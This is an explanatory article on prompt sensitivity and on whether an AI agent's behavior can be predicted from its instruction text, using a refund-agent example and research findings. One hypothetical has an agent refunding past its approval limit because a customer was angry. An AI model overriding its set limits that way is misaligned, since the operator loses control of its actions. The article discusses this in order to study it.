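# Prompt sensitivity in language models and the limits of predicting behavior from instruction text

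## What it means to predict an agent's behavior from its instructions

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies now run these models as agents, which work on a task over many steps and call tools such as a browser, a database or a code runner. Somebody at the company writes instructions in ordinary prose for what the agent should and should not do. Predicting the agent's behavior from its instructions means reading them before a run and saying what the agent will do. Some people want agents to follow instructions literally because a reader could then find the agent's errors in the text. Critics answer that models often behave differently when only the wording changes.

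### From a prompt to an action

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it responds. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. A 300-token answer takes 300 picks, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

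The usual way to pick is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability. Developers can adjust the draw with a number called the temperature, τ, which divides every score before softmax:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As τ approaches zero the program always takes the top token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. Commercial services only come close to this. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature 0 as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible. Some models no longer support the setting. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists temperature among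 the parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Developers should therefore expect some run-to-run variation, meaning different behavior when they run exactly the same prompt again.

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Instruction tuning, a later stage, trains it on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it responds to "Translate this sentence" with a translation. The tuned model still works by continuing text. An instruction is part of the same string as everything else, and it affects the output by changing the probabilities of what comes next.

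Developers mostly shape that string in two ways. They can include few-shot examples, which are worked cases of the task with their answers. These examples don't change the model's parameters, and Jurafsky and Martin think they help mainly by showing what the task is and what form the output should take, more than by supplying right answers. Developers also write a system prompt, which is instruction text that comes before the user's input and applies to the whole conversation or run. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long. Anthropic publishes the current and earlier system prompts of its consumer apps (Willison, 2026), so outsiders can at least read the text they would need to start from when predicting how those products behave.

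An agent adds a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes. The developer's code sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The developer's code (or, for some tools, the model company's servers) carries out the operation. The code then sends the model the whole conversation so far with the result attached, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

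*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt and adds the latest output and tool results. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and when the prompt grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. Each item in the prompt has a role that determines how much weight it should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

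Predicting an agent's behavior from its system prompt is harder than it sounds because the prompt is only the beginning of the model's input at step 40. The rest (database records, customers' messages, the model's own earlier output) does not exist yet when someone reads the prompt in advance.

### Literal compliance and inferred intent

For example, a customer-service agent at an online shop might have a system prompt that includes the line "Refund orders under $50 without approval". It has tools to look up an order, issue a refund, and forward a case to a human supervisor. A customer asks for a refund. The record shows an order total of $60, a discount of $15, and a payment of $45.

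Literal compliance means acting on the instruction's words, without adding or substituting what its author probably wanted. The order total is $60, which is not under $50, so a literal agent forwards the case. Inferred intent means acting on a judgment of what the author wanted, even where the words don't settle it. Such an agent might conclude that the author wanted to spare supervisors from small sums, note that the refund is only $45, and issue it.

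Neither disposition settles the case that cleanly. The literal agent's answer depends on the shop's database, where a field named "order total" happens to hold the price before the discount. If the software stored only the amount paid, the same agent with the same instruction would refund. Strictly, the instruction also only permits refunds below $50. Nearly every reader assumes that the rest need approval, which is already a small inference about intent. The agent that goes by intent may have guessed the wrong purpose. Perhaps the author set the limit because expensive goods attract fraudulent returns, in which case the $60 price is what matters. The instruction is underspecified because it leaves open something its author cares about.

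Developers of current models describe both dispositions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that the model does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made, and recommends this literalness for pipelines where developers want predictable behavior. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a model that must decide based on its best guess of what the user wants when it meets something its instructions did not cover. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about the company's document on how its models should behave, says that models should attend to both the "letter and spirit" of instructions, and that agents should fill in missing details while controlling real-world side effects.

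The disposition also depends partly on the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a user who types "can you suggest some changes" and gets suggestions, but may have wanted the changes made. It then offers two passages for the system prompt, one telling the model to infer the most useful likely action and proceed, and the other telling it to hold off until the user explicitly asks for changes. So "literal agent" can describe a trained tendency, an instruction, or some of each.

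### Prediction, tracing and correction

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, says that clear rules offer more predictability up front and make violations easier to identify. A shorter companion piece, *Claude's new constitution*, adds that rules make actions more testable but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. These are different benefits, and the idea that people can identify an agent's errors from its instructions combines several claims, three of which are useful to separate.

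Prediction means using only the instruction text to say what an agent will do before it runs. Tracing means finding the part of the text that caused an error after the error has occurred. This is usually done by ablation, which involves removing or replacing one part of the prompt and running it again to see what changes. Correction means editing the text so that the error stops and nothing else breaks.

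A person can correctly predict what an agent will do with an instruction and still fail to fix the instruction. Anyone who knows how the database works can foresee that a literal agent will forward the discounted order. The shop decides this is a mistake and changes the line to "Refund without approval if the customer paid under $50". The discounted order now goes through, but the edit can introduce a more expensive error. If the payment field records only the credit card charge, the agent will also refund without approval a $400 order for which the customer paid $360 with a gift card and $40 by credit card.

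People can sometimes trace an agent's behavior to an instruction afterwards, even when they could not have predicted it. Suppose the system prompt also includes "Be generous with loyal customers", and the agent refunds a regular customer's $70 order on the spot. Nobody reading the two lines beforehand could have said with confidence which one the agent would follow. If the shop then deletes the line about loyalty, replays the case many times and sees the refunds stop, it has decent evidence that the line caused the refund.

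The reverse happens when two lines lead to the same action. If the instruction "Ask a supervisor about any order with a discount code" is added to the original limit, a reader will easily predict that the $60 order goes to a supervisor. But if the shop later decides this is an error and removes only one of the lines, the agent may still forward the order because of the other. An ablation that removes one line at a time would then show no effect from removing either.

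A developer can also correct an error without tracing its cause. One who doesn't know why the agent keeps forwarding discounted orders might add "Compare the amount after discounts with the limit" and find that this fixes the problem without causing others. Developers fix plenty of ordinary software this way. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that anyone understood the error.

### Three reasons the behavior might change

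If the agent forwarded the $60 order on Monday and refunded an identical one on Tuesday, what happened in between matters a good deal.

When an agent acts differently on two runs, the difference may be run-to-run variation rather than a change in its action probabilities. Write p(a | x) for the probability that the agent takes action a when given prompt x, and suppose that under the original wording it forwards a certain kind of order with probability 0.9 and refunds it with probability 0.1. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A reader could in theory predict the 0.9 perfectly and still be wrong about a particular run, so it matters whether a prediction concerns a single action or a rate.

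A one-word edit, such as changing "under" to "over", can nearly reverse an instruction's meaning. The distribution of the agent's behavior should then change, and if it didn't, that would be a problem with the agent.

In the third case, someone rewrites the line as "Issue refunds without approval for orders below $50". A competent reader would say that this asks for the same thing, so the change is meaning-preserving. If the probability of forwarding the order drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent's behavior has changed although the meaning of the request has not. Of the three cases, only this one counts as prompt sensitivity.

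Researchers draw the boundary of "same meaning" in different places. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) includes changes of wording, of template and even minor spelling errors. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) has a language model rewrite each instruction in several ways, among them a thorough paraphrase and a shift into a legal, academic or casual register. The strictest definition comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They treat a prompt as an instruction, some examples and the item to solve, and write a formal grammar for how the examples and the item are laid out. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same field names; capitals, punctuation after the field name, spacing and the style of numbering may differ. "Order total: $60" and "ORDER TOTAL - $60" would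 pass. Their measure of sensitivity, the spread, is the best score minus the worst across equivalent layouts:

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

where m is a score such as accuracy, pᵢ is a layout and D is the set of test items.

It is harder to confirm that a paraphrase preserves an instruction's meaning. "Only orders under $50 may skip approval" seems to repeat the refund line, but it stresses the restriction rather than the permission, and a careful employee might read it as a request for more caution. *When Stability Fails* (2026), which gives models the same table of gene measurements under different prompts, notes that two of its wordings differ slightly in emphasis, so a difference in output might reflect either sensitivity to language or a subtle change in what the prompt requested. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) hold the model,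 the input and the sampling procedure fixed, vary only the prompt, and ask whether behavior changed in the direction the new prompt implied. If the "only" version makes the agent forward more orders for approval, the change is at least consistent with the new emphasis, whereas a change in spacing implies no direction to test.

An agent that behaves consistently across reruns of one prompt may still behave differently when the prompt is reworded. For example, it could forward the order in 100 out of 100 runs under one wording and refund it in 100 out of 100 under another. It would show no run-to-run variation in that test, but as much prompt sensitivity as the test could measure. Distinguishing prompt sensitivity from run-to-run variation requires repeated runs of each wording, because a difference between single runs could come from either.

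### Errors of following and errors of ignoring

The literal agent erred by following its instructions when it forwarded the $60 order and left the customer waiting two days for $45 that the shop would gladly have paid. Anthropic describes a similar case in software review. If a developer instructs a model to report only high-severity issues, the model may find smaller bugs but leave them out because it judges them below that bar. The developer sees fewer reported bugs and may think the model is a worse reviewer, when it actually followed the instruction more faithfully than earlier models did.

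An agent that refunds an $80 order without asking anyone has made the other kind of error. The instruction does not permit the refund on any sensible reading, and the agent acted as if the limit were absent. A reader who predicted the agent's behavior from the instructions would have been wrong, even though the wording was not at fault. Extra text, such as a second reminder of the limit, might still change the behavior.

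OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) draws a different distinction, between misunderstanding a task and making a mistake in carrying it out. An assistant may misunderstand the task on its own, or a third party may mislead it with malicious instructions hidden in a website. It may also understand the task but make an error, such as giving an incorrect medication dosage. A refund agent that understands the rule but refunds $54 to a customer who paid $45 has made this second kind of mistake. The refund line did not cause the mistake, and no reader of the line would have predicted it.

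The agent's actions alone often don't reveal which kind of error occurred. Suppose the agent refunded the discounted order without approval, and the shop's owner objects. The agent may have compared the $45 payment with the limit, and so followed the instruction under a reading the owner hadn't considered. Or it may have noticed the $60, seen that the limit applied, and refunded the order anyway because the customer was angry. The log entry is the same in both cases. Rewriting the instruction to specify which amount counts would address the misreading, but might not stop the agent from ignoring the limit.

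## The case that literal compliance makes errors predictable and correctable

People who want agents to follow instructions literally can admit that holding up the $45 refund was a mistake, because they only claim that such mistakes are easy to foresee and fix.

### The argument

At full strength, the argument goes like this:

1. The author of the instructions, and anyone the author shows them to, can read the whole text before the agent runs.
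2. A literal agent acts on that text and adds no hidden guess about what the author wanted.
3. What the agent does depends on what the text says, and not on how it is written. **(Prompt sensitivity threatens this premise.)**
4. So if a literal agent carries out its instructions competently and the author dislikes the result, the fault is in the text. Either a line says the wrong thing or a line is missing.
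5. So the author can foresee the agent's errors by reading the text, find the lines that cause them, and edit the errors away.

An agent that goes by intent might decide that the $50 refund limit exists to spare supervisors. The author can't see that guess in advance, the agent may guess differently on the next order, and rewriting the refund line may not change the guess. Literal agents may well make more errors, since authors forget things. But a shop that processes ten thousand orders might reasonably prefer fifty errors that all come from one bad line to twenty with unrelated causes.

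The premise about wording is a separate assumption, though it is easy to mistake for part of what "literal" means. An agent that makes no guesses about intent could still forward the $60 order when the refund line is in capitals and refund it when the line is in lower case. An author can predict behavior from reading the instructions only if their meaning determines what the agent does.

Randomness is less of a threat to prediction. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specifications* that engineering with language models needs better task descriptions, and they point out that a perfectly clear specification can describe a random system. Their example is a queue in which customers arrive at an average rate λ and a server handles them at an average rate μ. Nobody can predict when the next customer will come, but the specification implies that the server is busy a fraction λ/μ of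 the time. Run-to-run variation is therefore no obstacle to an author who predicts how often a model will behave in a given way.

### Correction by adding a sentence

OpenAI has come close to endorsing the part of the argument about correction. In *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model released in 2025, the company writes that it trained the model to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred intent more liberally. If the model does something unexpected, it says, one sentence "firmly and unequivocally clarifying your desired behavior" is "almost always sufficient". In the next paragraph, the company calls AI engineering an empirical discipline and language models nondeterministic, and advises developers to build tests and iterate often.

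These passages are compatible because the promise about one sentence applies only to correction, after the model has already done something the developer failed to predict. OpenAI also reports that three short reminders (keep going until the problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, plan before each tool call) raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by close to 20 percent. This result is encouraging for correcting agents by editing their prompts but less so for predicting their behavior, since few readers of the original prompt would have guessed that it needed a line telling the agent not to stop early.

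Some advice in these guides conflicts with the premise about wording. OpenAI found that when a prompt contains long documents, instructions work best when placed both before and after them, and that a single copy works better before them than after. Moving an instruction doesn't change its meaning. Anthropic tells developers that removing Markdown, a simple formatting notation, from a prompt can reduce Markdown in the answer.

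Anthropic has also presented literalness as an advantage. Its 2025 *Claude 4 best practices* describes models trained to follow instructions more precisely, and warns customers who liked the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models that they may now have to ask for it. In its guide for Claude Opus 4.8, the company describes the benefit of literalness as "precision and less thrash". A developer who wants an instruction to apply widely has to state its scope, for example by asking for a format in every section and not just the first.

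The same guide probably has the best example of this argument. Anthropic attributes the software reviewer's failure to report small bugs to phrases in the prompt such as "be conservative" and "don't nitpick". It suggests either asking the model to report every issue with a severity and confidence level, then filtering the results in a later step, or setting a threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behavior, a failed test or a misleading result. A careful reader of the prompt could have predicted the error, traced it to the wording and fixed it there, although Anthropic still tells developers to check the new wording against test cases.

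Two other details in the guide are less favorable to this case. Anthropic says that the model is most literal at lower levels of "effort", a setting that controls how much computation it spends, so a reader would need to know the setting as well as the text to predict how literally the model will follow an instruction. The guide also says that in web design the model defaults to cream backgrounds and serif type, and that telling it not to use cream tends to produce a different fixed palette instead of variety. The model has obeyed, but a reader couldn't have predicted the new palette from the instruction. Even a literal model has to fill in what the text leaves open, and it does so with habits from its training. Naming the colors works because it leaves less for the model to fill in.

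Stoica and colleagues generalize that remedy. They distinguish a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to check the result, and they argue that software became reliable because engineers write both. Clear descriptions let engineers verify, debug and replace a component. They think most ambiguity in prompts exists only because precise writing is hard. In one of their examples, a model asked for a program that counts the word "The" in a file wrote one that ignored capitalization. Adding "Make the comparison case-sensitive" to the prompt fixed it. In another, a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a late-model Chevrolet for $1. They would have given the chatbot an explicit rule about valid prices and used software to monitor its offers.

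But Stoica and colleagues do not think clear text is enough, and they treat the ability to follow a clear prompt as a separate problem. They describe the usual way of debugging these systems as trial and error, like changing a few lines of a huge program and hoping for the best. So they support the argument as a goal for engineering, but were fairly pessimistic about how well people could trace errors at the time.

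### What literalness costs

Newer guides put less weight on literalness. Anthropic lists literal instruction following among the distinctive traits of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not of Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. The omission may only mean that the trait is no longer new, since the list mostly covers differences from earlier models. But the advice has also changed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends one brief instruction over a list of every unwanted behavior, and says the model tends to do better when it knows the reason for a request. It warns that instructions written for older models are often so prescriptive that they can make the output worse. It also reports that the model occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email, and tells developers to state explicit limits.

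OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, which makes no claim about literalness, suggests telling the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" when a detail is unclear, state them, and keep working. Stoica and colleagues had earlier proposed something similar for the question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?". If the model answers with the flying time between Venice, Italy, and Paris, France, a user who meant the towns in California and Texas can see what went wrong. Stating assumptions helps users trace errors because it makes the model's guesses about intent visible without forbidding them. It does little to help users predict errors, because an assumption appears only after the agent has made it.

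Some defenders of obedient AI want it to follow the intent of instructions as well as their wording. Boaz Barak's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) describes hypothetical AIs whose only goal is to follow instructions, "not just the words but our intent". Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes that people find errors by probing the AI, which should faithfully explain its reasoning and actions at any level of detail. Literalists would rely on the instruction text for this instead.

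Barak still wants clear written rules, partly for a reason unrelated to prediction. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) argues that people can debate rules, decide on them and then all follow them, including those who disagreed. OpenAI keeps a log of changes to its rules for this purpose. Barak also thinks models should use common sense in situations nobody foresaw, as judges do, but only to interpret the rules and the intent behind them. He therefore rejects the premise that the agent should add no guess about intent.

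Barak was responding to Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which accepts much of the case for literal compliance. Anthropic says that rules make behavior more predictable and violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. It concedes that relying on judgment means giving up some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It still prefers judgment because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their goal.

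Anthropic gives two main reasons for this preference. One is that Claude is highly capable, and people let experienced professionals use their judgment instead of giving them rigid checklists. The other is how training might generalize. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

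The worry about training barely applies to the shop, which writes its refund limit into a system prompt and doesn't retrain anything. The shop can accept that worry and still want a literal agent. The point about capability does apply, but it concerns how many errors the agent makes, and the literalist was asking how easily people can foresee them. Anthropic itself favors firm rules where errors have severe consequences, where judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. A refund limit arguably meets the last condition, since customers have an incentive to talk an agent out of it.

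Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution, acknowledged in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking personally, that in many cases a reader cannot tell from the text what Claude will do. Carlsmith said stricter rules would help a bit, but a model given strict rules often follows them and behaves worse as a result. On this account, the literalist is roughly right that rules make behavior more predictable, and the disagreement is about whether the added predictability justifies the loss in quality.

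Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways a model could relate to its constitution. It could treat the document as law and keep asking what it requires, so that changing the document should change the model's behavior. Or training could use the document to form the model's character, much as parents raise a child with values that the child may keep as an adult even if the parents change their minds. Anthropic takes the character approach with Claude. Correcting an agent by editing text assumes that the agent treats the text as law, which is a more natural assumption for a system prompt than for a document that shapes training.

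### When readers disagree about what a rule says

The argument also depends on the text having one clear meaning. If competent readers interpret a rule differently, its author can read it carefully and still predict the wrong behavior.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues measured how often this happens when the readers are language models. They rephrased 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude as requirements on a response. Five openly available models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85 percent for two rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and one about indicating "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

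The measure counts a case as disagreement if even one of the five judges dissents, so it shows more disagreement than a comparison of two readers would. Suppose that each judge independently departs from the usual verdict 13 percent of the time. All five then agree in just under half of cases (0.87⁵ + 0.13⁵), although any two of them agree 77 percent of the time. The rules are also much vaguer than most rules a shop would write. "Refund orders under $50 without approval" can mislead, as the discounted order showed, but it is less open to interpretation than a duty to benefit humanity.

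Defenders of literal compliance can reply that authors should fix unclear rules before anyone relies on them. Anthropic suggests a cheap way to find such rules, which is to show the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, Anthropic writes, Claude will be too. (The argument needs the converse as well, that a prompt clear to the colleague will be clear to Claude, and Anthropic doesn't promise that.)

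He and colleagues tested two more systematic remedies. The first keeps the rule's wording and tells every judge how to read it. They drew twelve methods of reading from legal practice, including a narrow one that keeps to the text and a broad one that considers the rule's purpose. Without such guidance, the five models leaned toward broad readings, though not for every rule. On the five rules that divided the models most, the judges disagreed most, or nearly so, when given no method. Literal reading is one such method, so this result supports prescribing a method, although which methods helped depended on the rule.

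The second remedy rewrites the rule. One model read each rule in all twelve ways, and He and colleagues measured disagreement among the twelve verdicts as entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of readings that reach verdict y. D is 0 when all twelve readings agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one version, it wrote ten per round and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement. In another, they trained the model with rewards for agreement and for small edits. The table shows the average disagreement for the five rules they chose, on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

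| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and related rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect the right to" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
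| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These large drops show that a rule's author can greatly reduce ambiguity, but they are weaker evidence that the revised rule is the one the author intended. Three of the revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which any irrelevant answer satisfies. For example, a soup recipe complies with a rule against promoting torture but not with a rule to oppose it. This change probably accounts for some of the new agreement. He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. They also tested the rewrites on one model reading in twelve ways, so the near-zero figures don't show that different models, or people, would agree.

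The reply has another problem. Seven people compared the original and revised rules, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table. If they were right, changes that preserved the meaning greatly affected the model's verdicts, which is the kind of sensitivity the argument has to rule out. Otherwise, the procedure reached agreement by replacing the rule. A defender's best answer is that an ambiguous rule has several meanings and the rewrite chose one. That is plausible for "minimize", which could mean reducing risk as far as possible or merely making some effort to lower it. But the author still has to check that the rewrite chose the right meaning.

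## The case that sensitivity to wording breaks the link

Critics of the argument for literal compliance can attack its premise about wording.

### The argument from equivalent texts

Suppose every competent reader agrees that two system prompts ask for the same thing, but an agent behaves differently under them. Someone who predicts behavior by understanding the text must make the same prediction for both prompts, so the prediction will be wrong for at least one. If the agent takes some action with probability p₁ under one prompt and p₂ under the other, a reader who predicts q for both will be off by at least half the difference in one case:

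max(|q − p₁|, |q − p₂|) ≥ |p₁ − p₂| / 2

In the refund example, the chance that the agent forwards the order fell from 0.9 to 0.6 after a harmless rewording. The safest prediction is 0.75, which is off by 0.15 for either wording. Reading the instructions more carefully or making them clearer won't improve the prediction, since both versions were already clear.

The argument works only if the texts are equivalent, and some paraphrases are equivalent only in certain contexts. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are roughly equivalent in many settings. But someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love other dogs, so "chihuahua" and "dog" are not always interchangeable.

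A defender might answer that readers can learn a model's quirks. Someone who knows that a model does badly when field names end in a colon can foresee errors by reading the prompt, even though that prediction comes from experience with the model and not from the meaning of the text. This only works if the quirks follow rules simple enough to learn, so it matters whether people can predict the effects of wording as well as how large those effects are.

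### Early findings on examples and instructions

The first findings concern GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and other models of that period. None of these findings describes a current system.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, arranged each of ten sets of four labeled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. They used each ordering to prompt a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters to judge whether new reviews were positive or negative. Reordering the same four examples could move the model's accuracy from 54.3 percent, little better than chance, to 93.4 percent.

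In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues looked for a pattern in the good example orders and found none that carried over between models. One order gave 88.7 percent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6 percent with the second largest. When they ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the correlation between the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05. Greater size made accuracy steadier on film reviews, where the larger model had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but did little for separating subjective from objective sentences, where the figure was 7.3 points. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effect of order with that of choosing different examples, still reports that universally good orders are hard to identify.

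Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, gave models instructions with different meanings and often got the same behavior. They wrote more than 30 templates for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some suited the task ("Are we justified in saying that…?"), some asked for a different task, and some contained only an irrelevant remark, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

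T0++, a model tuned on instructions for many tasks, scored 78 percent without examples when the instruction fit the task. It also scored 78 percent when the prompt asked whether the sentence was grammatically correct. Every sentence in the test was grammatical, so a model that followed that prompt would have scored 52.7 percent. Anyone who predicted T0++'s answers from the grammar prompt would have expected it to do the wrong task.

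That pair is an extreme case. Without examples, only T0++ did significantly better on average with apt instructions than with each of the other kinds. Most of the other results came from models that Webson and Pavlick had further trained on 4 to 256 solved cases, which can teach a task even if the instruction is useless. GPT-3 had 16 examples in its prompt instead of this training, but it too did about equally well with apt, misleading and irrelevant instructions. The conclusion that models don't use instructions as people do also rests on an assumption about how people would behave, as *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), a follow-up with the same setup, points out.

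Webson and Pavlick also found ordinary prompt sensitivity. Two of their models learned much more slowly when the required answers were words like "agree" and "disagree" than when they were "yes" and "no".

### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues define equivalent layouts strictly, which avoids most doubts about whether two layouts of a prompt mean the same thing. They built this definition into FormatSpread, a tool that estimates how well a model performs with the best and worst layouts of the same prompt.

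In their grammar, a basic field consists of a name, a separator and a slot for text, as in "Passage: [text]". The grammar joins fields with a divider such as a line break, and it can number the items in a list with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Sclar and colleagues limited the separators and dividers to ones that people typically use. Further rules exclude unnatural results, such as a line break inside a field when the fields share a line. The grammar could reproduce the layouts of more than 100 existing tasks.

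Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 runs. FormatSpread saves most of them with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many options. For each layout i, it expresses what the trials so far suggest about accuracy as a probability distribution:

θᵢ ~ Beta(α + Sᵢ, β + Nᵢ − Sᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of items tried with that layout, Sᵢ is the number the model got right, and α and β encode a starting guess. In each round, the program draws one value of θ for every layout, tests the layout with the highest draw on a new batch of items, and updates that layout's counts. Layouts that have scored well or have had few trials get most of the runs. Half the runs go to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst. With 51,200 runs, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the runs evenly among the layouts came within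 4.

Across 53 tasks with ten random layouts each, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. A wider search over 320 layouts found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and a median of 17 points and a maximum of 88 for LLaMA-2-70B. By the inequality above, if the spread is 76 points, a reader's prediction of accuracy must be wrong by at least 38 points for one of the two layouts. For the median task, the unavoidable error is less than 4 points, which many developers could accept.

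In one task, the model reads a short passage and identifies whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. The table shows two of the task's layouts, with a slash for the line break.

| Layout | Accuracy, ranking the valid answers | Accuracy, matching the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| passage:[text] / answer:[text] | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| passage [text] / answer [text] | 82.6% | 33.2% |

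The layouts differ only in whether a colon or a space follows each field name. In the middle column, the model's answer is the valid option to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so the score of 4.3 percent with colons means that they steered the model toward wrong answers. In the last column, the model's generated text must begin with the right answer, and there the colons helped. The scoring method may explain part of the sensitivity that researchers report, an issue that *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines, but here the layout made a large difference under both methods.

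Sclar and colleagues also looked for rules for predicting which layouts work. Capitalization and spacing almost never predicted accuracy by themselves. The separator after the field name was a better predictor, with at least two choices giving clearly different results in 22 percent of tasks. They also tested chains of three layouts, each one small edit away from the last. If accuracy changed smoothly, the middle layout would usually score between the other two, but it did so about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. When one of two layouts worked better for one model, it also worked better for another in only 56 to 61 percent of cases, where chance would give 50.

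### Paraphrases

Agents' instructions are more likely to vary in wording than in their use of colons. For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had a language model write many paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks. A person then checked each paraphrase and removed the faulty ones. The researchers added paraphrases that others had written by hand for 14 more tasks, and tested 20 models.

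Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the prompt "Write a word that excludes the letter…" raised accuracy from 19 to 81 percent for Flan-T5-XL and lowered it from 54 to 12 percent for the smaller Flan-T5-large. The same edit could also have opposite effects on a single model. Putting quotation marks around the two words that GPT-3.5 had to compare raised its accuracy from 4 to 70 percent when the question was "Which one is longer?" and lowered it from 55 to 24 percent when the question was which had "a greater number of letters".

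Mizrahi and colleagues chose these pairs because the differences were large. When averaged over all the instructions where they could swap "excludes" for "lacks", the scores of 12 of 16 models changed by less than 10 points. The missing-letter test probably had only 26 items, one for each letter of the alphabet, since its percentages all fit that number. Even with so few items, a change from 5 correct answers to 21 is very unlikely to be luck.

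The tests so far reworded only a standing instruction. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) reworded whole user requests to a chatbot. They used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each request, corrected them by hand, and had a version of GPT-4 compare the models' responses with its own. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate was 54.9 percent when counting only the best result for each request across the original and its ten paraphrases, and 9.4 percent when counting only the worst.

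This 45-point gap probably exaggerates the effect of wording. Because of run-to-run variation and inconsistent judging, the best of 11 responses will beat the worst even if all 11 come from the same prompt. The main results don't include a same-prompt comparison. The average difference between two phrasings picked at random was 16 points, which is a more cautious estimate, though chance could account for some of that too.

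Cao and colleagues then tried to predict which phrasings would do well, using the probability each model assigned to the prompt's wording and a classifier trained on one model's internal activity. Neither method worked. When they showed ChatGPT two phrasings and asked which would help it respond better, it picked the right one 50.2 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. These results seem to count against predicting behavior by reading the prompt, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the difference between phrasings was luck, which nobody can predict from a prompt.

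### One character and newer models

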